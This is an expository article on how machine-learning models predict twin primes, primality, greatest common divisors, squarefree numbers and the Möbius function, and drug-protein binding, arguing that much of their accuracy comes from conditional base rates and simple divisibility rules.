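A fixed rule based on small divisors shows how much information remains at large scales. In *Counts Converge, Spacings Do Not*, Lu sorted all 3,424,502 twin pairs up to 10⁹ by the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7). Apart from the smallest pairs, they fall almost equally into 15 remainder classes, compared with 48 for primes in general. A rule could therefore call p a twin if the previous prime is p − 2 or if p falls into one of the 15 classes, where p + 2 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

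This rule finds practically every twin. It correctly leaves unmarked 72% of the isolated primes near 5 × 10⁸ and 70% near 10¹⁶, so its recall sum falls only from 0.72 to 0.70. Also checking for the divisors 11 and 13 would raise the sums to 0.78 and 0.76. Because such rules work almost as well at the largest scale, the regularities they use must still be present there, yet the network does about as well as the rules at the smallest scale and much worse at the largest.

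Kakkar explains the rising recall by saying that the same remainders "operated against a more homogeneously isolated background" at large scales. But the network classifies each prime separately, and its input doesn't include how common twins are nearby. A rule based on remainders alone gives two primes with the same remainders the same answer, whether twins are common or rare around them.

A better explanation is still favourable to the network. Among primes that pass the test with the 15 classes, the share that are lower members falls from about 21% near 5 × 10⁸ to about 11% near 10¹⁶. If the training weights fully offset the rarity of twins, the network should call a prime a twin when its chance of being one exceeds the twin share in the training data, roughly 13%. A network that had learned how twins become rarer would therefore stop calling these primes twins somewhere around 10¹⁴. That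 would be an achievement, since the training data contains nothing beyond 10⁹. It would also mean that recall depended on the base rate after all, through the network's decisions.

To do this, a network needs some information about the size of p. Kakkar writes that the features "encode no absolute scale information", but one of the six input groups consists of scale features. Setting that group to zero at the smallest scale lowers recall on twins by 0.217. The previous gap also gives some information about size, since the average gap is about 20 near 5 × 10⁸ and about 37 near 10¹⁶.

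Recall may instead have risen only because the scale features were far outside the training range and pushed the outputs towards one answer, as can happen when networks receive unfamiliar inputs. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the network primes near 10¹⁶ with the scale features of smaller primes, and by ranking the primes at each scale instead of applying the 50% threshold.

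Safe primes are the most extreme case of a network marking fewer cases. Recall on them falls from 0.997 at the smallest scale to 0.077 at 10¹⁶, and Kakkar calls the signal increasingly unlearnable. But the network also marks fewer primes as safe, down from about 12% to 0.9%. Dividing recall by these rates gives a lift of about 8 at the smallest scale and about 9 at 10¹⁶, so the primes it marks are about as likely to be safe, relative to chance, as before. Kakkar does warn against reading the smaller number of marks as better filtering, and the isolated primes needed the same check.

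### A steadier model that looked weaker

Kakkar also trained XGBoost, the decision-tree method, on this task. Near 10¹² the models compare as follows.

| Model or rule | Recall on twins | Recall on isolated primes | Recall sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeFamilyNet | 0.764 | 0.887 | 0.651 |
| XGBoost | 0.955 | 0.844 | 0.799 |
| Network with focal loss | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Network with asymmetric loss | 0.790 | 1.000 | 0.790 |
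| Previous gap only | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Previous gap and the 15 classes | 1.000 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

XGBoost's recall on twin primes falls only from 0.996 at the smallest scale to 0.955 at 10¹². Kakkar counts this steadiness against the model, reasoning that if it had learned the structure of the primes, its recall should fall as twin primes become rarer, in line with Hardy and Littlewood's formula. If it had memorised its training data, its recall would be flat or erratic.

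This is hard to reconcile with the argument about isolated primes. If recall doesn't depend on how common a family is, we shouldn't expect recall on twins to follow their density. The 15-class rule's recall on twins stays flat because divisibility works the same way at every scale. Kakkar also cites the close correlation between each family's recall and its share of the primes, with an R² of 0.991 for isolated primes and 0.984 for twins. But with only five points, any two quantities that both change steadily with scale will correlate strongly.

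Kakkar also objects that XGBoost's precision is substantially lower at large scales, which suggests that it keeps its recall by marking too many primes. This may be right. The asymmetric-loss network shows how misleading a sum over two outputs can be, because an output that calls every prime isolated would also have a recall of 1.000. A sound ranking needs each output's recall on both kinds of prime. But marking many primes is not evidence against learning divisibility. The rule with the 15 classes uses only divisibility and the previous gap, yet it marks 36% of all primes near 10¹² as twins, and only about 27% of those marks are right.

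### Inputs that already contain the answer

When Kakkar also gave a network the gap to the next prime, the network's recall on twins and isolated primes was 1.000 at most scales. Kakkar presents this version only as an upper bound, because the two gaps together determine whether p is a twin.

An input can also reveal the answer less obviously. *Learning twin primality from pairs of modular-inverse graphs* (Weissblat, 2026) represents each number n as a graph with n points, labelled 0 to n − 1. A line joins two points if their product leaves a remainder of 1 after division by n, and a point may be joined to itself. A point has no line exactly when its label shares a factor greater than 1 with n. If n is prime, 0 is the only such point, so the share of points without a line is 1/n. If n is composite, there are others, and the share is at least 1/√n − 1/n.

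A graph network and a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, both identified twin pairs perfectly from these graphs, even near one million, without retraining or a new threshold. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, was 1.000, so both recalls were perfect. Base rates can't explain such a score. But to draw the graph, a computer must already have found which smaller numbers share a factor with n, and that settles whether n is prime. Weissblat points out that counting the unjoined points gives an exact test with no training.

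### Primality from binary digits

Kakkar cites the "near-zero true positive rates" of earlier attempts to predict primes as part of the motivation for PrimeFamilyNet. This refers to Kolpakov and Rocke's XGBoost experiment on binary digits in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*. They trained on four fifths of the numbers and tested on the rest, and report that the true positive rate was very small and declined as the numbers grew.

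True positive rate is another name for recall, but the declining figures in the tables are shares of all numbers. Among 24-digit numbers, 2.2% were both prime and marked as prime. Only 6.4% of these numbers are prime, so even a perfect classifier would score 6.4% on this measure. Dividing 2.2% by 6.4% gives a recall of about 35%. The other figures in the tables allow a full comparison with random picking.

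| | 18 binary digits | 24 binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Marked as prime | 30.3% | 32.2% |
| Both prime and marked | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Recall | 33.7% | 34.8% |
| Precision | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| Lift | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Recall sum | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| Recall sum from marking every odd number | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The share that Kolpakov and Rocke track fell by 25%, while a perfect classifier's would have fallen by 27%. Recall rose slightly, but so did the prediction rate, and lift fell a little. Random picks at the same rates would have found 30.3% and 32.2% of the primes. The model beat those figures by roughly 5 and 26 standard deviations, on test sets of about 52,000 and 3.4 million numbers, which is too much to be luck. The paper's conclusion that the model did "no better than guessing" is therefore slightly too harsh but close to the truth.

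The comparison with odd numbers points to a more serious problem with the experiment, because a decision tree could exclude every even number with one test of the last digit. If the model's marks on odd numbers were no better than random picks among them, only about 56% of its marks at 18 digits, and 54% at 24, fell on odd numbers, so it barely used the most informative digit. Something in the training or data preparation probably prevented it from doing so, and the published code might show what.

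Other results also suggest that the setup was at fault. Lee and Kim's sparse code gave a recall sum of about 0.78. Their networks' false alarms included many semiprimes, which are products of two primes. A rule based on small divisors would mistake semiprimes with two large factors for primes.

### The claim that primes are unlearnable

Kolpakov and Rocke expected their model to fail because of a theoretical argument based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. They write the primes up to N as a string of N binary digits, with a 1 in each prime position, and argue that this string is incompressible, or algorithmically random. This means that no program much shorter than the string can output it.

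The argument assigns each prime p a probability of 1/p and treats the primes as independent random draws. Each draw carries about ln N units of information. There are about N/ln N primes up to N, so together they carry about N units, which matches the number of digits in the string. From this the paper derives an expected true positive rate of about (ln N)/N, which tends to 0 as N grows. For N = 2²⁴, the rate is about one in a million.

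A longer version of the theory, *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2023), extends the conclusion to any machine learning model, regardless of data and computing power. The conclusion can't hold for recall in the usual sense, because a program that labels every number prime has a recall of 1 on any string, even a random one.

The string can also be compressed. A short program can test each number for primality and print all N digits, so its length is a constant plus the information needed to specify N. Kolpakov and Rocke acknowledge that a program can list the primes and that their independence assumption doesn't seem to hold fully, but they maintain that the result still holds for large N.

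Base rates alone allow compression. At a base rate of 6.4%, a string of independent random binary digits carries about 0.34 bits of information per digit, so an efficient code could shorten it by almost two thirds. Using the fact that no even number above 2 is prime lowers the figure to 0.28. Label frequency accounts for the drop from 1 bit to 0.34. The further drop to 0.28 comes from a conditional base rate, which a model can learn.

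A failed model would be weak evidence for the theory. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (2025) notes that failure can't show whether the data, the size of the model or the information in the input was insufficient. A success is more informative. *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (Breccia, Gerace and colleagues, 2025) reports one that bears on the claim that earlier primes don't help to predict later ones.

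Each number up to 10¹¹ was replaced with a code for the shape of its factorisation. The code shows how many different primes divide the number and how their exponents factorise in turn, but not which primes they are, so all primes have the same code. A transformer with 87 million parameters read the codes for a long run of consecutive numbers and predicted the next one. Its precision and recall on primes were both close to 0.3.

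Only 3% to 4% of numbers are prime at the scales tested, so the lift is roughly 8 to 10. Discarding the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives a lift of only 4.4, and reaching 8 this way would require discarding the multiples of every prime up to about 90. The transformer saw the shapes of the composite numbers between earlier primes as well as the primes themselves. Breccia and colleagues also tested a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical predictor. It reproduced the overall frequencies of the codes about as well as the transformer did, but had very low precision and recall on individual codes.

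## Squarefree numbers and common divisors: guessing the commonest answer in each group

The networks trained on primes gave one of two answers for each number, so many different rules could explain their scores. A task with many possible answers gives better evidence, because each wrong answer helps identify the rule that produced it. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two given integers, such as 40 for 160 and 120. Charton used only the models' answers to describe almost completely what they had learned.

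### Accuracy and the number of divisors mastered

Charton drew random pairs of integers between 1 and one million and wrote them as digits in a chosen number base. The greatest common divisor of a random pair is k with probability 6/(π²k²), where π is the circle constant, not the base rate. The divisor is 1 for 60.8% of pairs, 2 for 15.2% and 3 for 6.8%, and it exceeds 100 for 0.6%. A program that always answers 1 is therefore right about 61% of the time.

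Accuracy on random pairs depends mostly on the smallest divisors, so Charton also tested each model on about 1,000 pairs for every divisor from 1 to 100 and counted how many divisors the model had mastered. The table gives both scores for six bases. The last column is a calculated accuracy, explained below.

| Base | Divisors mastered, out of 100 | Accuracy on random pairs | Accuracy from the commonest answer in each group |
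|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 1 | 61.3% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 7 | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 13 | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| 6 | 19 | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| 30 | 27 | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| 420 | 38 | 96.8% | 97.0% |

In base 30, a model that is wrong about 73 of the first 100 divisors is still right on nearly 95% of random pairs. In base 211, the model is no better than a program that always answers 1. Larger models didn't help. In base 30, accuracy was 93.3% with fewer than 300,000 parameters and 93.4% with 714 million.

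### One answer for each group

The base matters because the last few digits of a number reveal some of its divisors. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, but no single digit shows whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. Charton's base-10 model could tell pairs whose greatest common divisor was 5 from pairs where it was 10. But it answered 5 when the greatest common divisor was 5, 15 or 35, and 1 when it was 1, 3, 7, 9 or 11.

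The model predicted the smallest divisor in each group of pairs it could not tell apart. This divisor is also the most common in the group, because larger divisors occur in fewer pairs. The model had learned some divisibility tests, which define the groups, and then based its predictions on how often each divisor occurs within a group.

This rule is enough to calculate the accuracy. The base-10 model is right unless the two numbers share a prime factor other than 2 or 5. Two random numbers are both multiples of a prime p with probability 1/p², so the chance that they share no such factor is the product of 1 − 1/p² over all primes except 2 and 5. That comes to 84.4%, and the model scored 84.7%. The calculation assumes that a model recognises every power of the primes in its base, which is only roughly true. Charton reports the best of six runs, which may explain why some scores are slightly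 higher than the calculated values.

The models learned the divisors in sudden steps. In base 30, one model could predict 17 divisors correctly early on. It learned 25, 50, 75 and 100 together after about 50 epochs of 300,000 pairs each, and another group at about epoch 220. In base 1000, the loss stayed flat for 100 epochs, and then accuracy on pairs with divisor 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within the next five. As with the facts about invented people, a flat loss did not mean that the model had stopped learning.

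### Changing the training frequencies

If the models output the most common answer in each group, changing the frequency of answers in training should change their outputs. Charton tried several such changes, always testing accuracy on ordinary random pairs.

One change made small numbers much more common in the training pairs, so that one-digit numbers appeared as often as six-digit ones, but kept the frequencies of the divisors the same. The base-10 model then mastered 48 divisors instead of 13, and its accuracy rose from 84.7% to 97.6%. The easy examples evidently helped it learn new divisibility tests.

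Charton also made large divisors more common in training by making the frequency of each divisor k proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². Models in bases above 1000 mastered 87 to 91 divisors. In base 2, the model mastered 17 divisors, up from 7 in the original experiment, but its accuracy fell to 16.5%. It had not learned to answer 1, the right answer for 61% of the test pairs, because it had seen too few examples with that answer.

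The most informative change gave every divisor from 1 to 100 the same frequency, so that no answer in a group was more common than the others. The base-10 model still grouped pairs by their divisibility by 2 and 5, and at most points in training it still gave one answer per group, but that answer changed from epoch to epoch. For the group containing 1, 3, 7 and 9, it was 1 at epoch 266, mostly 19 at epoch 267, 73 at epoch 268 and 7 at epoch 269. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in one epoch, while the number of mastered divisors stayed about the same.

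In the original data, the smallest divisor in a group is also the most common, so a model that preferred small answers would have looked the same as one that preferred common answers. The preference for small answers disappeared when the frequencies were equal, which supports the frequency explanation. Making a larger divisor the most common in its group would be an even more direct test.

With equal frequencies and a base of 1000, a model eventually mastered 95 of the 100 divisors. It did worst on divisors 1, 2 and 3, getting 43%, 74% and 85% of pairs right. Weighting these results by how common each divisor is gives an accuracy of at most 60% on random pairs, even if the model was always right on the other divisors up to 100. That is slightly worse than always answering 1. Both scores are needed, because accuracy measures success on typical pairs and the number of mastered divisors measures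 how many different answers a model can produce correctly.

### Squarefree numbers and a disguised input

David Lowry-Duda used Charton's code for a related question in *Studying number theory with deep learning*. A whole number is squarefree if no square of a prime divides it, so 10 is squarefree but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if n is not squarefree. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so μ(6) is +1 and μ(30) is −1.

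The proportion of positive integers that are squarefree is 6/π², or 60.79%, which is also the proportion of pairs with greatest common divisor 1. The two match because, for any prime p, a random number is a multiple of p² with probability 1/p², and two random numbers are both multiples of p with the same probability. Always answering "squarefree" is right 60.79% of the time. The most common value of the Möbius function is 0, at 39.2%, while 1 and −1 each occur about 30.4% of the time.

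A network can easily beat these baselines if it receives the number itself. The slides *Can a neural net learn the Möbius function?* describe a network that did much better than chance by answering 0 for multiples of 4 and choosing +1 or −1 at random otherwise. That rule is right for 55.4% of numbers. Also checking for multiples of 9 and 25 identifies squarefree numbers with about 97% accuracy, because most numbers that are not squarefree are multiples of a small square. Lowry-Duda's 2026 talk *Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory* reports that networks trained for longer reach nearly 100% on squarefree numbers and nearly 70% on the Möbius function. A program that recognised squarefree numbers perfectly and guessed the sign would score 69.6% on the Möbius function, so the networks need not have learned anything about the sign.

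To see whether a model could learn anything else, Lowry-Duda gave it only the remainders of n after division by each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. For 25, these are 1, 1, 0 and so on. The third remainder shows that 5 divides the number but not whether 25 does, because 5, 10 and 15 also leave a remainder of 0. The 100 remainders together determine any number up to about 10²¹⁹, but recovering the number from them takes a long calculation.

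The training data contained 1.8 million numbers up to 10¹³, and the transformers had about 10 million parameters. Within two passes of 100,000 examples, they were well above the baselines:

| | Squarefree or not | Möbius function |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 60.79% | 39.2% |
| Trained model | 70.64% | 50.98% |

Longer training and changes to the model brought no improvement.

### Explanations that failed

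Lowry-Duda first suspected that the model was reconstructing something about n from its remainders, and trained similar models on tasks that would need the same ability. A model given the remainders for the first 10 primes could not output n. One given all 100 remainders could not predict whether n was in the lower or upper half of the range. Another could not work out the remainder for 3 from the other 99. A fourth did poorly at finding the remainder when n is divided by 4, which surprised him because a multiple of 4 is never squarefree.

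He also replaced the first 100 primes with the next 100, from 547 to 1223. These remainders also determine n, but the model did no better than chance at recognising squarefree numbers. If it had been reconstructing n, the larger primes should have worked about as well. Only about 11% of numbers are multiples of at least one of these primes, and those are almost as likely to be squarefree as other numbers, so a model could learn little from any single remainder.

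This failure suggested that the small primes mattered most. A model that received only the remainders for 2 and 3 scored 70.1%, nearly as high as the model with all 100. In the later talk, Lowry-Duda described a quicker way to find this out by scrambling some of a trained model's inputs and seeing whether its accuracy drops. Scrambling everything except the remainders for 2, 3 and 5 had practically no effect.

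### Why parity is enough

Every even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number, since a second factor of 2 would make it a multiple of 4. The even squarefree numbers up to a limit therefore match one to one with the odd squarefree numbers up to half that limit. There are about half as many of these as there are odd squarefree numbers up to the full limit, so a squarefree number is about twice as likely to be odd as even.

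Two thirds of 60.8% is 40.5%, and one third is 20.3%. Half of all numbers are odd, which gives the rest of the table.

| | Squarefree | Not squarefree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 40.5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| Even | 20.3% | 29.7% | 50% |
| Total | 60.8% | 39.2% | 100% |

An odd number is squarefree with probability 81.1%, and an even number with probability 40.5%. The best guess from parity alone is therefore "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones. This is right for 81.1% of odd numbers and 59.5% of even ones, which averages to 70.3%. For the Möbius function, guessing 0 for even numbers and +1 for odd ones is right exactly half the time.

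The same reasoning works for any prime p. Multiples of p are p/(p+1) times as likely to be squarefree as numbers overall, and other numbers are p²/(p²−1) times as likely. The paper's general formula for multiples leaves out the p in the numerator, but its worked figures include it. Sorting numbers by whether they are divisible by 2 and by 3 gives four groups.

| Group | Share of all numbers | Squarefree | Best guess: squarefree or not | Best guess: Möbius function |
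|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, not a multiple of 3 | 33.3% | 91.2% | Squarefree | +1 or −1 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 16.7% | 60.8% | Squarefree | 0 |
| Even, not a multiple of 3 | 33.3% | 45.6% | Not squarefree | 0 |
| Multiples of 6 | 16.7% | 30.4% | Not squarefree | 0 |

The best guesses in the fourth column depend only on parity, so adding the remainder for 3 leaves the accuracy at 70.3%. Larger primes never change the best guess for an even number, and they change it for an odd number only if several small primes divide it, as with multiples of 105. Lowry-Duda calculates that an ideal guesser using the first 25 primes would score only 70.34%.

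The model scored 70.64%, and the published counts of its answers add up to 20,000 test numbers. In a sample that size, chance alone shifts the score by about 0.3 percentage points, so the difference is not evidence that the model knows anything more.

For the Möbius function, testing for the second prime, 3, does help. Among odd multiples of 3, 39.2% have the value 0, and 30.4% have each of the values +1 and −1. A program that answers 0 for every multiple of 2 or 3, and +1 for everything else, is right 51.5% of the time. The transformer's 50.98% is lower by an amount that chance could explain, so a baseline with two divisibility tests accounts for its entire score.

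### Equal accuracy from different answers

The model and the parity rule have almost the same accuracy on squarefree numbers, but they don't always give the same answers. We can compare the two using the published counts.

| | Parity rule | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 70.6% |
| Share labelled squarefree | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Recall on squarefree numbers | 66.7% | 77.9% |
| Recall on other numbers | 75.8% | 59.4% |
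| Recall sum | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The model must have labelled some even numbers squarefree, since only half of all numbers are odd. If it had chosen them at random, its accuracy would have dropped to about 68%, so it must have favoured even numbers with a better than average chance of being squarefree.

Even numbers without small odd prime factors are the best candidates. Half of them are multiples of 4, and almost all the others are squarefree, so either guess is right about half the time. Suppose a program labelled a number squarefree if it was odd, or if it was even and had no odd prime factor below about 70. Its figures would be within a percentage point of the model's in every row of the table except the recall sum, where the two would agree to within 0.01. Other rules might fit too, but the model probably used other remainders besides parity, in cases where they hardly affected its accuracy.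 This would also explain why scrambling the larger remainders barely changed the score.

### Predicting a function and computing it

The models did not learn to distinguish +1 from −1. When Lowry-Duda removed all numbers that are not squarefree, accuracy on the Möbius function stayed at about 50%, which was chance because the two remaining answers were equally common. In the original task, the models' whole advantage over the baseline came from recognising when the answer was 0.

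He says he had trouble explaining the scores at first because he confused predicting a function with computing it. Computing the Möbius function μ(n) means following a procedure that gives the right value for every number, and the best known procedures essentially factorise n. A model can predict μ(n) just by being right more often than some baseline, and a correlation is enough for that. Other mathematicians he consulted tended to ask how one could compute μ(n) from remainders, which drew attention away from what the model was doing.

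A randomised procedure that is right 70% of the time on every number can be made almost perfectly reliable by repeating it and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for the parity rule, whose 70% is the share of test numbers it gets right. The rule gives the same answer every time, so it is always right about 7 and always wrong about 6, 10 and 14.

Charton's models fall between the two. They correctly determine whether certain numbers divide both members of a pair, then guess the most common answer in each resulting group. Their method resembles a sieve, in which each new prime splits the existing groups. It is unlike Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute a greatest common divisor by repeated division.

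### Methods that provably cannot learn the sign

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proves that several families of learning methods must fail to predict the sign as the numbers grow, so this failure need not be the fault of one model or its training. The theorems cover two ways of presenting a number: by its remainders when divided by many primes, or by its digits in a fixed prime base. In both cases, each remainder or digit is represented as a point on a circle.

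The trivial answer in these theorems is 0 for every number, which is close to the average value of the Möbius function. Its mean squared error is 0.608, the share of squarefree numbers. Recognising squarefree numbers doesn't lower this error, because without information about the sign, the best prediction for a squarefree number is still 0, halfway between +1 and −1. The theorems are therefore compatible with Lowry-Duda's 50.98% accuracy, which came entirely from recognising zeros.

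Pozdnyakov considers three kinds of learning method:

- Kernel methods transform the input in a fixed way and then fit a linear formula. They include support vector machines. To beat the trivial answer by a useful margin, they need more examples than any fixed power of the number of digits.
- Noisy gradient descent trains a network on the average slope of the error over all inputs, plus some random noise. With a number of steps and a precision that grow only as a fixed power of the number of inputs, the chance of beating the trivial answer by a useful margin tends to 0. This holds for fully connected networks of any depth and width.
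- Correlational query methods never see individual examples. They ask how strongly the Möbius function correlates with functions of their choice, and receive approximate answers. They need either too many questions or too much precision to be practical.

The proofs depend on a symmetry. A fully connected network whose starting weights are drawn at random from a bell curve has no preferred direction, so rotating all the circles in its input doesn't affect how well it learns. When the inputs are remainders, this rotation amounts to adding a constant to n. A network that could learn μ(n) would therefore learn μ(n + 1), μ(n + 2) and every other shifted copy equally well. The shifts wrap around to 0 after the last number in the range. These copies differ so much that no single function correlates noticeably with many of them, so the part of the training signal that would distinguish them is too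 weak to stand out from the noise.

A quantity called the alignment, A, measures how much the copies have in common. In this setting it is the largest squared correlation between the Möbius function and any regular wave. For gradient descent with T steps, noise level τ and a cap of R on the size of each slope, the probability of beating the trivial answer by a margin ε is at most

(R/2τ)√(TA) + A/ε

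If the alignment is small, this probability is also small unless T or R/τ is very large. For remainders, the bound on A comes from a theorem Harold Davenport proved in 1937, but Pozdnyakov had to prove a new one for digits in odd prime bases.

Transformers such as Lowry-Duda's fall outside the theorems for several reasons. They learn their own representation of each digit or remainder, so rotating the original circles has no equivalent for them. They also learn from small batches of individual examples, which can be strictly more powerful than learning from noisy averages. Finally, for 100 remainders, the theorem concerns all numbers up to about 10²¹⁹, whereas Lowry-Duda's numbers stopped at 10¹³. Pozdnyakov nevertheless conjectures that no method can learn the Möbius function in any meaningful sense.

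The symmetry assumption is necessary because the theorems concern a single, known function. Without it, one could choose a network whose starting weights already compute the Möbius function. Pozdnyakov proves a stronger limit on gradient descent, without assuming symmetry, for a function chosen at random from a large family of similar ones.

Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026), in *Arithmetic Functions and Learning Theory*, also prove a limit on learning functions that assign +1 or −1 to the squarefree numbers up to R. They measure each function's complexity by how evenly it spreads over waves of different frequencies. Any method that works for every function at or above a certain complexity threshold needs a number of examples proportional to R. The Möbius function exceeds that threshold.

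That result also applies to transformers, but we can infer little from it about the Möbius function itself. The family is so large that its members can produce every possible pattern of +1 and −1 on a fixed share of the squarefree numbers. Nobody could learn an arbitrary pattern without seeing much of it, and Burstein and colleagues state that their bound concerns the family as a whole. They also point out that the Möbius function has a very short description but belongs to a family that is hard to learn from data. People who argue that primes are unlearnable because no short program can list them confuse the length of a description with the difficulty of learning from data.

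### What the generalized Riemann hypothesis changes

Pozdnyakov notes that the bounds improve under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a full computer check of the proof found no errors, and neither did a second, independently written checker. The improved bounds therefore no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

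The sum of μ(n) times a regular wave over all numbers n up to X would be about X if the two matched perfectly. Davenport's theorem shows that this sum is smaller than X divided by any fixed power of log X. Assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, Roger Baker and Glyn Harman proved a much stronger bound, that the sum is at most about X^(3/4). The correlation is then at most about X^(−1/4), and the alignment, which is its square, is at most about X^(−1/2).

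Using this in the theorems for remainders raises the resources needed for learning from more than any power of log X to about the square root of X. With the first 100 primes, log X is about 500 and the square root of X is around 10¹⁰⁹. A kernel method would need roughly that many examples, ignoring constants and small corrections that the theorem doesn't specify. For digits in a fixed base, the resources needed now grow almost exponentially with the number of digits d. The exponent is of order d/(log d)², compared with only d^(1/10) in the unconditional theorem.

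The same proof also settles the ordinary Riemann hypothesis. This is equivalent to the statement that the values of μ(n) up to N add up to no more than about √N in size, as they typically would for coin flips. The simplest baseline, always answering +1 for squarefree numbers, is therefore right half the time, to within roughly 1/√N.

Even with the proof, the theorems do not apply to transformers, because they still require the assumptions about symmetry and training method. The proof also does not affect the bound on examples by Burstein and colleagues, which never depended on it. They discuss a stronger estimate, in which the sum with any wave is at most about X^(1/2), but this does not follow from the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

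### Where the 51% challenge stands

*Studying number theory with deep learning* ends with a challenge to train a model that distinguishes μ(n) = +1 from μ(n) = −1 with probability above 51%. The time needed to compute the inputs must grow no faster than some fixed power of log n. In the February 2026 talk, Lowry-Duda described the earlier experiments but no solution. Two months later, Pozdnyakov's theorems ruled out several standard methods for large numbers.

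Taken literally, however, the challenge is easy at the scale of the original experiments. Mathematicians have known since 2002 how to test whether a number is prime within such a time limit, so a model may receive the result as an input. Every prime has a Möbius value of −1, and primes make up about 3.5% of all numbers up to 10¹³, or 5.7% of the squarefree ones. A model that answers −1 for primes and +1 for all other squarefree numbers is 55.7% accurate, because it correctly labels every prime and every number whose value is +1, which is half the cases.

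This is another prediction from a conditional base rate, and its advantage shrinks as primes become rarer. Its accuracy drops below 51% at about 72 digits. Dividing out small prime factors before testing whether the rest is prime would extend the range, but not indefinitely.

A stricter version, still open, would require the model to stay above 51% however large the numbers become. Möbius randomness, a long-standing but loosely stated conjecture, implies that no fast method can succeed. A model that succeeded would therefore be important evidence against the conjecture, provided that it scored higher than the primality rule at every size tested.

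## Drug binding: predicting from how often each molecule was labelled positive

A program can correctly label 70% of numbers as squarefree or not by using only how often odd and even numbers are squarefree. In drug data, a group with its own base rate can be as small as a single molecule. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, and researchers train models to predict which molecules bind to which proteins. If nearly all of a protein's training examples are positive, a model can predict that the protein will bind again without considering the other molecule.

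Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023) showed in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind* that a leading deep-learning model scored no higher than a baseline that uses only how often each molecule was labelled positive. Work from 2026 finds similar weaknesses in newer models.

### Positive and negative links

A molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand. Laboratories measure the pair's dissociation constant, K_d, which is lower when the two bind more tightly. To turn these measurements into a classification task, researchers choose a threshold and label pairs with a K_d below it positive and pairs above it negative.

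The labelled pairs form a network whose nodes are proteins and ligands. Each label is a positive or negative link between one protein and one ligand, and a node's degree is its number of links. Chatterjee and colleagues studied the network behind DeepPurpose, a model that takes a ligand's chemical structure and a protein's amino acid sequence as text strings. Its training data came from BindingDB, a public database of binding measurements.

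The degree ratio of a molecule is its number of positive labels divided by its total number of labels. It is a conditional base rate for a group of one molecule. The ligand Ripk1-IN-7, for example, has one positive and two negative labels in the training data, so its degree ratio is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33.

Most molecules in the data have labels of only one kind:

| | Only positive labels | Only negative labels | Both | Total |
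|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ligands | 3,084 | 6,539 | 793 | 10,416 |
| Proteins | 168 | 556 | 667 | 1,391 |

The degree ratio is therefore exactly 0 or 1 for 92% of the ligands and 52% of the proteins. Most molecules have few labels, but a few hubs have very many, and hubs tend to bind more tightly. The rank correlation between a molecule's number of labels and its average K_d is −0.47 for proteins and −0.29 for ligands. This may be partly because chemists keep testing proteins for which they have already found good ligands.

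DeepPurpose's predictions followed these ratios closely. Across proteins, the rank correlation between the degree ratio and the model's predictions was 0.94.

### A baseline built from label counts

To find out how far the counts alone could go, Chatterjee and colleagues used a configuration model. This is a standard tool of network science that fixes how many links each node has and treats everything else as random. Their version works as follows:

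1. Count the positive and negative labels of every protein and ligand in the training data.
2. Consider all possible networks of these molecules, and find the probability distribution over them that reproduces the counts on average and is otherwise as random as possible (the one with the highest entropy).
3. Read off the probability of a positive link, p⁺, and of a negative link, p⁻, for each pair.
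4. Score the pair as p⁺/(p⁺ + p⁻), since every pair in the test has one label or the other.

The equations simplify in a way that makes the baseline's limits clear. For ligand i and protein j, the odds of a positive label are

p⁺/p⁻ = aᵢ × bⱼ

where aᵢ depends only on the ligand and bⱼ only on the protein. The baseline therefore ranks the ligands in the same order for every protein. It has no way to represent a ligand that suits one protein and not another, which is the main thing a drug designer wants to know.

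If the protein is new, the score is the ligand's degree ratio, so Ripk1-IN-7 gets 0.33 with every new protein. If both molecules are new, every pair gets the same score, which is the overall share of positive labels.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared the models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random positive pair scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The overall base rate doesn't affect the AUC, but differences in base rate between molecules can raise it.

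On the BindingDB data, DeepPurpose and the configuration model, a baseline that was given no chemical structures or protein sequences, both had an AUC of 0.86. DeepPurpose had a slightly higher area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.64 against 0.61.

### Shuffling the structures

Equal scores don't prove that two models work the same way. As a further test, Chatterjee and colleagues shuffled the chemical structures and protein sequences in the training data, so that each molecule received another's structure but kept its own positive and negative labels. DeepPurpose's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84.

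After the shuffle, a structure can still identify a molecule, even though it describes a different one. The model can learn that a certain string of text usually comes with a positive label. This helps only if the test pairs use the same swapped structures as the training pairs.

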